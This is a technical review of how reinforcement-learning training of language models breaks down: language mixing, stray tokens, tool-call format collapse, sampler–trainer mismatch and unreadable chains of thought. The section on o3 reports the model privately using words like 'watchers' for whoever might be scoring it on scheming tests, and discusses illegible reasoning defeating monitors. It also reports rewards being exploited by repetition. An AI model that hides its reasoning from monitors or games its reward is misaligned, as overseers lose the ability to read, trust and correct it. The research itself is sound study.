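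Li and colleagues also examined switches one at a time. They blocked a switch that the model was about to make, or forced one where it was undecided between languages, and let it finish the problem both ways. A switch was beneficial if only the version with the switch reached the right answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral otherwise. To find places where the model was undecided, they used this quantity:

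```
H = (p_en + p_zh) × (−q_en log2 q_en − q_zh log2 q_zh)
q_en = p_en / (p_en + p_zh),  q_zh = p_zh / (p_en + p_zh)
```

Here p_en and p_zh are the probabilities that the next token is English or Chinese. H is 0.6 if both are 0.3, and it is close to zero if either probability is.

Of 2,670 switches on the entrance exam problems, 76% were neutral, 14% beneficial and 10% harmful. The count includes forced switches, so it doesn't describe how the model switches on its own, but it suggests that most single switches make no difference to the answer. Some of the benefits and harms may be luck, because changing any one word can change the course of a long solution.

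They then trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts which of the three labels applies to a possible switch. Its inputs are the main model's internal activations at that point, the direction of the switch, the value of H, and whether the model was about to switch by itself. During generation, they used the probe to block switches it predicted to be harmful and force those it predicted to be beneficial.

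Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 on the entrance exam problems, averaged over five random splits of the data. Each split held out about a fifth of the problems for testing, so the average gain was one or two problems out of 100 on MATH500 and less than one out of 24 on the exam. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy rose by 3.33 points, or one problem, with a probe trained on the exam problems, and did not rise with a probe trained on MATH500. The results support the idea that some switches help and others hurt, but the gains are too small to show that a probe can reliably distinguish the two.

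Wang and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an experiment with logic puzzles, in which responses without mixing were more accurate. Li and colleagues object that the experiment used a small model and only one kind of puzzle. That objection is fair, but most of their own evidence comes from one model and from mathematics.

### Dense switching and stray characters

Lin and Jurgens tested whether the density of language switching predicts wrong answers, adjusting for the reasoning model, the prompt language and question difficulty. In their 7,000 chains of thought, density had no significant effect on accuracy.

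They found an effect in a later set of 80,532 responses in seven languages, from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. Denser switching was associated with wrong answers, with a coefficient of −0.10 on the log-odds scale. A more even balance of languages was associated with correct answers (+0.18), as were switches that used the right word for the meaning (+0.18). The odds of being correct were about 1.5 times as high for responses mainly in English as for responses mainly in the prompt's language.

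The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the later set is more than ten times larger and covers different models, languages and tasks. Together they suggest that density is at most a weak sign of trouble, and that a long stretch of reasoning in a second language is a more reliable sign of trouble than constant switching between languages.

Neither result shows that dense switching causes errors, because a model that is struggling may switch more. The closest test of causation was fine-tuning on ordinary sentence translation into English, which lowered the density of switching and raised accuracy by 1.7 points in languages with little training data. But the translation practice could also have raised accuracy by helping the model understand the question.

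Of the four kinds of mixing, random foreign tokens are the most closely linked to a deteriorating model. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* found the highest rate in the most degraded test checkpoint available, where a detector flagged 19.9% of responses. The stray tokens were brief, and the reasoning mostly continued as if they weren't there.

The stray tokens came from the way models sample text. Where one appeared, the most likely token was normally a sensible one, often "the", and the three most likely tokens typically held about 70% of the probability. The rest was spread over a very large number of unlikely tokens, and sampling sometimes picked one of them. The chance of this happening at least once grows with the length of the output. If the chance of drawing a nonsensical token is one in 100,000 at each step, an output of 20,000 tokens has about an 18% chance of containing at least one.

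Preventing the sampler from choosing extremely unlikely tokens cut the rate at that checkpoint from 19.9% to 0.1% without changing the weights. Cleaner text can therefore result from the sampling settings alone, as with DeepSeek's change of temperature. Stray tokens still matter during training, because the ZAYA1 team found that training was likely to reinforce them when they appeared in rewarded outputs.

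A single odd token can disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's outputs and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes outputs in which this difference was extreme for just one or a few tokens. The sampling program gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the training program gave it as little as 0.01. As more outputs contained such tokens, the model's choices became more random, the updates grew larger and the reward eventually declined.

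These tokens were not necessarily foreign, and the sampling program assigned them high probabilities, unlike the stray characters in ZAYA1-8B. This is evidence that a few abnormal tokens can accompany a collapse, but not that foreign characters cause one. It also suggests monitoring token probabilities as well as languages, since a language detector would miss an abnormal token that was an English word. The ZAYA1 detector already combines low probability with rarity, and its developers found it useful as a metric but too imprecise for deciding which outputs to penalize.

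## How do answer tags and tool calls break down during training?

A model that gives a single answer usually makes fewer format errors as training goes on, because it gets no reward when it makes one. When a model uses tools over many turns, errors can instead become more common, because a bad call stays in the conversation and can affect the next one. In the worst cases, every call fails.

### Single answers

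A correct solution can get a reward of 0 if the model leaves out a closing tag, reaches the length limit before giving the answer, or writes the answer outside the part of the output that the parser reads. Suppose 8 of 16 outputs reach the right number, but 2 of those 8 lack a closing tag. Six outputs get a reward of 1 and ten get 0, so under GRPO the six have an advantage of about +1.29 and the ten about −0.77. Every output that lacks the tag is among the ten, which training makes less likely, so the error should become rarer.

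This correction only works if at least one output in the group passes. If all 16 fail, the group gives no training signal and the error can persist. A reward stuck at zero may therefore mean that the problems are too hard or that the parser can't find the answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed runs, lists three things to check first in that case: the variance within groups, the answer extractor and the format reward.

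Outputs that hit the length limit also lack a closing tag and an answer, but the model hasn't made a formatting mistake. Chains of thought often grow during training, so more of them can hit a fixed limit even while the model is improving. A plain count of invalid outputs would make this look like a decline. To distinguish truncated outputs from formatting mistakes, the training software has to record whether each output stopped at the limit or with the model's end-of-turn token. The usual remedy is a higher limit. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python, and raised the limit from about 16,000 to 24,000 tokens once the average length had leveled off.

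Some tag failures come from the developers' templates. Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, whose format requires a reasoning block before each action, even an empty one when reasoning is switched off. Their fine-tuning examples contained tool calls without the block, but during reinforcement learning their software inserted an empty block before every action. The model scored 20 on their test tasks after fine-tuning, then 0 after reinforcement learning. They blame the mismatch, but it is probably not the only cause, because the same model fell from 12.5 to 1.5 with reinforcement learning alone.

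### How one bad call affects later turns

To find out why tool use is so much less stable, Xue and colleagues compared two versions of the same training. Training went smoothly when the model wrote a single response with at most one block of code. When it could run code, read the result and continue over several turns, the updates repeatedly jumped in size and performance collapsed.

They attribute the difference to the text the tool returns. Software adds each result or error message to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Such text can be unlike anything in the model's training data, which makes its next choices more random. The unlikely tokens it picks then become part of the input to the next turn. In one of their rollouts, the model's tokens had high probabilities in turn 1, stretches of unlikely tokens appeared in turns 2 and 3, and turn 4 was nonsense. Their training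 already left the tool's text out of the updates, as is common, but the text still affects what the model writes next.

The nonsense in turn 4 came after a "void turn", a turn with neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Typical void turns contain half-written code, repeated text, or a sentence cut off because the model sampled an end-of-turn token too early. Void turns were rare in successful rollouts.

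Failed calls also make rollouts longer. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports that models were more likely to call a tool right after a failed call than after a successful one, and that they wrote more in total when their first call failed. Many retries work, but all the turns in a rollout share one advantage, so if the final answer is wrong, training penalizes the successful retry along with the failed call.

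### From stray tags to empty calls

Hao and colleagues followed a breakdown through its stages in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that they trained with GRPO on 300 questions from BFCL-V3. This benchmark asks a model to carry out requests, such as booking a flight, by calling simulated tools over several turns. The reward was 1 if both the calls and the final state of the simulated system matched a reference solution, and 0 otherwise. They sorted the outputs into four states:

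| State | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | An opening tag, a valid request naming the tool and its arguments, and a closing tag |
| Healthy response | Ordinary prose without tool tags |
| Text pollution | Prose with stray or unfinished tags, for example "The result is" followed by an opening tool-call tag and no request |
| Collapsed | An opening tool-call tag and an end-of-turn marker, or the marker alone |

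At first the model kept tool calls separate from its prose. Then fragments of tool tags began to appear in the prose, and later most outputs had collapsed. The reward dropped suddenly. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, jumped and stayed high.

Hao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens control tokens, such as tool tags and end-of-turn markers, more than the text between them. This is plausible, because every successful call contains the same tags while the requests differ. But their evidence is a count of the tokens the model wrote, which shows that the tags came to dominate the output but not why. An empty call gets no reward, so the reward can't have favored it directly. Once every rollout for a question is empty, however, all the rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The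 only remaining training signal is the penalty for diverging from the reference copy, and its weight in this experiment was just 0.0001, which may be why the model didn't recover.

To find out whether the model had lost the ability to use tools, they tested it on a second benchmark, ACEBench, in two formats. One was the format from training, and the other was ACEBench's own, which the model had not practiced. All scores are averages out of 100:

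| Training | BFCL-V3, trained format | ACEBench, trained format | ACEBench, unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.75 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Interleaved, with corrected failures | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Interleaved, with written reflections | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

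The second row is the strongest evidence that the skill survived. After GRPO, the model failed every ACEBench task in the format it had trained on, but it scored 24.75 in the unfamiliar format, slightly below its score before training. This doesn't show that GRPO taught the model anything. The evidence also covers only simple tasks, because even the untrained model scored 0 on ACEBench's multi-turn tasks in the unfamiliar format.

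The last two rows are for interleaved training, which alternates reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. After a block of reinforcement learning, Hao and colleagues collected the questions on which every attempt had failed, fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions, and resumed reinforcement learning. In the more successful version, another language model also wrote reviews of the attempts, and the fine-tuning data included them. Both versions prevented the collapse. Giving the model help during reinforcement learning itself did not work. Replacing one rollout in eight with a correct solution gave a BFCL-V3 score of 1.5, and providing hints in two of every eight rollouts gave 0.0.

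The last column shows that both interleaved versions scored less than half as much as the untrained model in the unfamiliar format. Fine-tuning without interleaving did even worse, at 0.0. The supervised examples seem to have tied the model's skill to one way of writing a call, so a developer who checked only format validity during training would miss the drop. The experiment used one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 300 training questions, so it's unclear how large the drop would be at scale.

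### Three collapses and three repairs

Zhang and colleagues describe a breakdown in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, and its cause is easier to identify. They trained the model on coding, terminal and office tasks at the same time. Office tasks were scored from 0 to 1, partly by a language model judge, and any score of 0.70 or more earned the full reward of 1. The judge was lenient about invalid calls, which is why a rollout in which the parser rejected calls 90 times earned the full reward at step 93. Two steps later, the parser was rejecting calls in 94.3% of all turns on office tasks, and at step 97 the collapse was complete.

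They went back to earlier checkpoints three times, adding a new measure each time:

| Run collapsed at | Restarted from | New measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 97 | Step 70 | Deduct 0.1 from the reward for each format error, down to a minimum of 0 | Degraded again at step 146 |
| Step 146 | Step 130 | Halve the response limit to 64,000 tokens and cut the maximum from 150 turns to 50 | Collapsed again at step 187 |
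| Step 187 | Step 170 | End the rollout at the first malformed call, with a reward of 0 | Stable through step 270 |

They also changed the grading so that only calls that had actually run could count toward completing a task.

Zhang and colleagues don't say why the first penalty failed, but the arithmetic suggests two reasons. Because the reward had a minimum of 0, a successful rollout lost its whole reward after ten errors, and further errors made no difference. If every rollout for a task contained that many errors, all the rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the penalty.

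The penalty was also too small to discourage malformed calls in a successful rollout. The training algorithm, RLOO, is similar to GRPO but compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. Suppose that in a group of eight, four rollouts fail with a score of 0.2, three succeed cleanly with a score of 1, and one succeeds with two malformed calls. That last rollout gets 0.8, while the other seven average about 0.54, so its advantage is about +0.26. Training would therefore reinforce the malformed calls, about half as strongly as the clean rollouts (+0.49). Under the final rule, the same rollout would get 0 and an advantage of about −0.54. Because rewards can't be negative, a rollout with a malformed call can never score above its group's average under that rule, even if it would otherwise have succeeded.

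Ending the rollout immediately also prevents the long series of failed repairs that would otherwise fill the model's context with bad examples. The shorter limits had only reduced this problem.

The evidence for the final repair is good but not decisive. The last run was stable for 100 steps, whereas the first repair lasted 76 steps after its restart and the second 57. Each run kept the earlier measures, so the strict rule might not have been enough without them. Still, it is fairly clear that the trouble stopped only after rollouts containing a malformed call could no longer be rewarded.

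### What else can start a collapse?

A lenient judge can't explain every case. Hao and colleagues used a strict reward, and many search and mathematics agents collapse even though they are trained with strict rewards. The other explanations concern how the updates treat correct steps, unlikely tokens and tool calls, and whether the software computes the updates from the right probabilities.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied Qwen2.5 models that answer questions using a search engine. They found that the probability the models assigned to their own correct outputs, which training should raise, stayed flat and then fell, even while the reward was rising. They call this Lazy Likelihood Displacement.

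The likely cause is that right and wrong rollouts overlap. A search agent's rollout can open with a good query and still end in a wrong answer. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of the wrong rollouts had found the same documents as the first search in a correct one. GRPO lowers the probability of everything in a wrong rollout, including the good query. Because the model represents right and wrong rollouts similarly, this also lowers the probability of the right ones. The effect is stronger when the wrong rollout was unlikely, so falling probabilities lead to larger harmful updates, which lower the probabilities further in what Deng and colleagues call a death spiral.

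Researchers tested individual updates by resetting the model for each question, applying a single GRPO update and measuring the change in the probability of correct outputs. In the last stage before collapse, that probability fell for more than half of the questions.

They also tried a remedy, a penalty that applies only when an update lowers the probability of a turn in a rollout with at least average reward. Without the penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 200. With a weight of 0.01 it lasted until about step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 it was still stable at step 500. The penalty also raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 0.350 to 0.480, even though the lower score came from the best checkpoint before collapse. Any penalty that slows training might delay a collapse, so stability alone wouldn't prove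 the explanation. The higher scores make the explanation more convincing because they show that the penalty did more than slow training.

Xue and colleagues blame the unlikely tokens themselves. They show that a token's contribution to the update is proportional to:

```
ratio × |advantage| × sqrt(1 − 2·P(c) + Σ_j P(j)²)
```

Here P(c) is the probability of the token the model wrote, the sum runs over all tokens it could have written, and the ratio is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With only two possible tokens, the square root is about 0.14 if the model wrote a token with a probability of 0.9, and 1.40, ten times as much, if that probability was 0.01.

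The ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when sampled can make this far worse. GRPO's clipping limits this ratio in most cases, but not when the rollout has a negative advantage and the token has become more likely since the model sampled it. In such a rollout, a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.002 has an uncapped ratio of 20. Rollouts that end in nonsense contain many unlikely tokens, and most have negative advantages because they fail.

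Their remedy is to leave every rollout with a void turn out of the update. They compared it with several alternatives on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and report each one's best score, in percent:

| Treatment of rollouts | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Use all rollouts | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Leave out those with the least likely tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Leave out those with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
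| Stop at a void turn, but still learn from the rollout | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Leave out those with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

These results are better evidence for the remedy than for the theory. If unlikely tokens were the whole problem, removing the rollouts with the least likely tokens should have helped more. Xue and colleagues reply that the cutoffs for those filters are hard to tune, and that leaving out a whole rollout also avoids penalizing its good early turns. This benefit fits Deng and colleagues' account.

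The fourth row is hard to reconcile with the final fix by Zhang and colleagues. They also ended the rollout at the first fault and kept it in the update with a reward of 0, and their run became stable. In the mathematics experiment, nearly the same treatment left most of the problem in place. The two faults differ, because a void turn contains no complete action, while a malformed call is a failed attempt at one. The starting models also differ. Zhang and colleagues started from a checkpoint of a capable 27B model saved before the collapse, when malformed calls were presumably still uncommon, whereas Xue and colleagues started from a base model that had only been pretrained. Punishing a fault may destabilize training only when the fault is common, but neither experiment tests this.

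In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve mathematics problems with a tool. Its accuracy rose, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

The paper adds up the advantages of all tool-call tokens. The total is negative whenever wrong rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones, even if most rollouts are correct. For example, suppose three of four rollouts are correct, with two turns and 40 tool-call tokens each, and the wrong one has six turns and 240 tool-call tokens. This version of GRPO averages the reward over turns, so the advantage is +1 for each correct rollout and −1 for the wrong one. The total is then 3 × 40 − 240 = −120, so training on this group discourages tool calls on balance. Retries make a negative total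 more likely, since wrong rollouts contain more of them. Averaging the update over tokens also gives long rollouts more weight, which turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

A correction that, among other changes, kept this total from going negative raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.6 percentage points for the 3B model and 4.6 for a 1.5B model. Leaving out void turns produced a much larger gain, though the models and baselines differ.

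### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

All these explanations assume that the training software computes its updates correctly. But the program that writes the rollouts (the sampler) and the program that computes the updates (the trainer) can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers, which changes how the results round. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through.

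The differences are usually, but not always, negligible. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the sampling program's top choice was "that", while the training program's was a colon and a line break.

The same paper introduces a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match the trainer's, and compares training with it to training with the standard one. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and the simple REINFORCE algorithm, the standard run's training reward rose to 0.574 at step 280, then fell to 0.255. The matched run's reward kept rising and reached 0.753. The runs were otherwise identical, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin training.

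Part of the harm is that an update can make a token more likely when it should become less likely, or the reverse. This happened to 17.3% of the tokens in the first ten steps of another run with the standard sampler, and to none with the matched sampler.

The programs also disagree when their weights differ. To save time, many systems let the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer moves on. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources by also computing each token's probability with the trainer's code and the sampler's old weights:

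```
log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)
```

Here q is the sampler's probability, and p_new and p_old are the trainer's probabilities with the new and old weights. The first bracket is the lag between the two sets of weights, and the second is the numerical difference between the sampler and the trainer. In the experiments, the numerical difference stayed about the same while the lag grew, because a biased update increases the lag, which then biases the next update.

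In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B trained on a number puzzle for 40 steps without any correction. Its accuracy started at 8.2% and ended at 46.5% with an up-to-date sampler, 26.4% with one that stored numbers at low precision, and 0.2% with one that kept its initial weights throughout. Outdated weights were therefore much more damaging than low precision, although a 40-step lag is extreme.

Researchers disagree about whether the numerical part of the mismatch stays fixed. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes during training and that smaller updates suppress it. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described a vicious cycle that is especially severe in reasoning models and agents. Forty steps are too few to rule out slow growth that would appear over hundreds of steps.

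Zhang and colleagues report another collapse that they say lag may explain, though they did not test this separately. In a later stage with four types of task, they tried updating the model on one type at a time. Between two updates on office tasks, the model went through three updates on other tasks, while some of its office rollouts still came from older weights. Tool use broke down and the office reward fell to zero by step 25. Training was stable when every update included all four types.

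These experiments measured rewards and probabilities, not tags, so they don't show that a mismatch specifically breaks the format. But it could do so if the sampler passes its output to the trainer as text. The trainer then has to split the text into tokens again and may split it differently. A tool-call tag that the model wrote as several tokens could become a single special token, and the update would reinforce a token the model never produced. Li, Zhou and Lan list this kind of mismatch and its fix, which is to pass on the tokens themselves.

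Deng and colleagues object that a mismatch doesn't explain why PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well a rollout is going, stays comparatively stable in the same search tasks. That is a reasonable argument against treating the mismatch as the only cause. But training collapsed in the matched-sampler experiment without any tools or search queries, so falling likelihood in search agents can't be the only cause either.

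### Which signal moves first?

The order of events differs between runs. In the table, entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so higher entropy means more random choices. Gradient size is the size of the update the trainer computes.

| Run | Moved first | Moved later |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks with a lenient judge (Zhang and colleagues) | Format: many rejected calls by step 93 | Reward, by step 97 |
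| One task type per update (Zhang and colleagues) | Entropy, with a peak at step 16 | Reward, at zero by step 25 |
| Small tool-use model (Hao and colleagues) | Format: stray tags in prose | Empty calls |
| Search agent (Deng and colleagues) | Likelihood of correct outputs, falling from about step 60 | Entropy and gradient size, surging after about step 120 as the reward began to fall |
| Python agent (Xue and colleagues) | Token probabilities, then void turns within a rollout | Gradient size |
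| Standard sampler, REINFORCE (*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*) | Reward and gradient size together, after step 280 | – |
| Standard sampler, GRPO (*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*) | Reward, from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650 | Gradient size, before a final collapse around step 1,665 |

Formatting errors gave the clearest early warning where the judge was lenient. Hao and colleagues report that stray tags appeared before empty tool calls, but they don't report how many steps passed between the appearance of the tags and the fall in reward.

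In the search agent, format checks gave almost no warning, because the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant while entropy rose as the collapse approached. The earliest signal in the table was the likelihood of correct outputs, which began to fall about 60 steps before the reward did. Tracking it takes more work than tracking format validity, because the software has to compare the probabilities of correct rollouts over time.

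The GRPO run with the standard sampler is the least encouraging case. Its reward fell by half in the first 700 steps, while the KL divergence between successive versions of the model, a common safeguard, stayed almost flat. The trainer computed both sets of probabilities for that comparison, so it missed the disagreement between the trainer and the sampler. *LongCat-Next* reports a more direct measure, the number of outputs in each batch in which the sampler and the trainer differ by more than 0.4 on at least one token.

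## Why does reasoning become unreadable, and does the unreadable text do any work?

A chain of thought can stay inside its tags, keep to one language and still be hard to read. Unreadable reasoning has several possible causes, and one of them, a badly configured server, has nothing to do with training. There is little evidence that models need the nonsense they write, but some of the odd words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 carry meaning.

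Unreadable text takes at least four forms, and one output can contain several of them:

| Form | Example | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed notes | "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." | an OpenAI model, on a coding task |
| Private vocabulary | "They can inspect vantage of conversation" | o3, before its safety training |
| Repetition | "Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible" | o3 |
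| Random words | "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" | DeepSeek-R1, on a chemistry question |

A reader can usually fill in the missing grammar of compressed notes. Private vocabulary is harder to understand because the model gives ordinary English words its own meanings, and random words have no meaning that a reader could recover. Repetition adds length without content. Verma saw loops of repeated phrases after 50 or more training steps and blames a reward that the model could exploit by repeating itself. Verma recommends penalizing either repetition or divergence from the reference model.

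### The odd words in o3

OpenAI doesn't give the public access to o3's chains of thought, so outsiders know them from published excerpts. An excerpt that OpenAI released with the safety organization Apollo Research contains the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The words "vantage", "overshadow", "parted" and "marinade" recur in the reasoning, and in some tests "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common there as in ordinary web text.

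Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, tracked three other words, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", through the reinforcement learning that built up o3's abilities, before any safety training. On five tests of whether a model schemes or deceives, early checkpoints rarely wrote these words. Later checkpoints wrote them more often, and more often used them to mean someone or something that might be checking or scoring the model, though the scenario in the prompt mentioned no such thing. Finding this took extensive manual reading. They contrast these words with "disclaim" and "illusions", which sometimes appear in degenerate text.

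The meaning of a word can change during training, so a reader who reads "aggregator" in its ordinary sense will miss what the model is reasoning about. The result doesn't show that this vocabulary helps o3 reach correct answers, because that would require a comparison with the same reasoning in plain words.

The repetition may have a different cause. Schoen has since said that checkpoints from before safety training lack the long runs of "disclaim disclaim illusions", and suspects that supervised fine-tuning on safety reasoning added most of them. If so, most of the strangest text in o3 didn't come from rewarding correct answers.

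### Jose's test of 14 models

To test whether unreadable text helps a model reach its answer, researchers need models they can run themselves. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and removed the answer choices to make them harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-4o graded the reasoning in chunks of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to less legible text.

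Every reasoning model Jose tested except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ did so often, although their final answers were coherent. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never did, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning caused the illegibility. Later chunks of the reasoning were less legible than earlier ones, and harder questions produced less legible text even after Jose adjusted for length.

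Jose then tested whether QwQ used the illegible parts. He cut each chain of thought at the first chunk with a score of 6 or more, closed the reasoning block, and made the model answer at once. The paper's abstract gives a 53% fall in accuracy, while Jose's own online summary gives a 36% increase in incorrect answers. The first figure counts correct answers and the second counts incorrect ones, and they can differ because his grader also had a label for partially correct answers. For example, if correct answers fell from 36 to 17 in a hundred while incorrect ones rose from 42 to 57, both figures would hold. (This reads both as relative changes, which neither text spells out.)

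The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cut also removes any readable reasoning that comes later. A model that starts producing unreadable text halfway through a long sum hasn't yet reached the total, so it will do badly if it has to answer there, whether or not that text was useful. Jose got similar results with chunks of 500 characters, but smaller chunks don't solve this problem.

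A better test would be to delete only the nonsense, fine-tune a model on the edited text, and compare it with a model fine-tuned on the original. One critic was 90% confident that deleting the nonsense would reduce performance by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for text as illegible as o3's, partly because the models he tried couldn't identify which words mattered. He had planned a similar experiment but never ran it.

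His other test avoids the problem of cutting. He sampled 100 answers from QwQ for each question and correlated legibility with correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged close to zero (r = 0.061). Because he compared attempts at the same question, difficulty can't explain the result. If unreadable text were a more powerful way to reason, the unreadable attempts should have been right more often. There is also no sign that unreadable text made QwQ much less accurate.

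### The re-run

Jose had reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host open models. His requests for R1 went to a host called Targon. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a note by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, describes a repeat of the experiment with the same code, questions and judge but a different host, Novita. (A first attempt also used Microsoft's Azure, which often returned no final answer.)

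| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Outputs scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jose reported that 29.4% of outputs were highly illegible. Although nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from Jose's data, both their figures are far above zero. No output from Novita scored above 5. Three scored exactly 5, and the problems the judge listed for them were chemical notation, repetition and unclear phrasing, not gibberish.

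Each run had about 300 outputs, so the gain of four percentage points in correct answers could be due to chance. The drop of 11.5 points in incorrect answers is much less likely to be. On the questions where Targon's outputs had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Some of that gap is a selection effect, since nostalgebraist picked those questions because of Targon's illegible outputs. Still, the readable version of R1 was at least as capable as the unreadable one, so it is unlikely that Novita was running a damaged copy.

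The cause of the problem at Targon is unknown. Both hosts seem to have stored the model's weights in the same 8-bit format, so low precision alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek's own service would have been the natural reference, but it no longer offered R1. In nostalgebraist's experience, badly configured servers make R1 lapse into "token soup", as if it were picking tokens almost at random. This can also happen in final answers, but Jose found those coherent. That may be because answers are much shorter than chains of thought, so they offer fewer chances for a lapse.

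Jose called the re-run "pretty convincing". He accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, and said he should have compared the accuracy of different hosts first. His results therefore no longer support the claim that R1 often reasons illegibly, and the contrast between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is no longer evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause. R1-Zero's mean score of 4.59 is also in doubt, though DeepSeek's own report of poor readability in R1-Zero doesn't depend on it.

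Jose's results for QwQ may hold up. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports another repeat of Jose's experiments, in which new QwQ outputs were about as illegible as Jose's, or more so. R1 again produced no garbled text, but it was again running on Novita, so the repeat adds little evidence about which host was at fault. GPT-4o gave Jose's original R1 outputs much the same scores as before, which rules out a change in the judge as the reason for the different R1 results.

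However, QwQ's high illegibility scores partly reflect things other than illegibility. Chains of thought with more than 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to score high, even though GPT-4o-mini judged almost all the foreign-language passages in a sample to be coherent in context. Frequent use of phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" also went with higher scores, but repetition did not. When other models graded the same outputs with the same instructions, they disagreed considerably.

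This further weakens the truncation test, because a chunk with a score of 6 could contain sound reasoning in Chinese, and cutting it would lower accuracy by removing that reasoning. The same researcher also gave QwQ complete chains of thought and had it answer from them. Less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for length.

Jose and nostalgebraist also meant different things by "helping". Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning could be worse than legible reasoning but still better than stopping early, in which case a monitor would be unable to follow reasoning that the model was using. nostalgebraist agreed, having meant only that illegible reasoning was no better than legible reasoning. The re-run supports that claim, but neither experiment settles whether illegible reasoning is better than stopping early.

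### What changes during training

Outsiders can't tell from a finished model how training affects legibility, because they rarely know what else the developer did to the text. In the discussion under *the unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on chains of thought, Schoen argues that words drift in meaning unless developers prevent it. nostalgebraist replies that models from many other companies write English far more ordinary than o3's. Schoen answers that those companies may have trained the reasoning to be readable. nostalgebraist objects that, on this view, a legible model could never count as evidence against drift. The objection holds for finished models, but legible checkpoints from a training run with known rewards could be evidence against drift.

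*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model, gives the clearest account of gibberish over a training run. Outputs with gibberish usually earn lower rewards, so gibberish becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it can increase, because some of these outputs succeed anyway and training reinforces them. This happened most in long software engineering tasks. Meta's remedy was to discard every output that contained a token meeting both of these conditions:

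```
token number > 100,000
log p < −log(128,256) − 2
```

The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and rarer tokens generally have higher numbers. The second condition means a probability below about one in a million, roughly a seventh of what each token would have if all were equally likely. The filter stopped the increase and worked better than detectors that used only probability and position. *CWM* describes the pattern but gives no rates, so it is unclear how common the gibberish became.

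This is good evidence that training can reinforce leftover tokens, which contribute nothing but happen to appear in correct outputs. But that reinforcement doesn't fully explain the increase, because GRPO's updates should roughly cancel out for harmless tokens and discourage harmful ones. A plausible explanation is that a few lucky successes make some gibberish more common, and the model then learns to reason correctly despite it. Once gibberish no longer lowers accuracy, rewarding correct answers doesn't discourage it.

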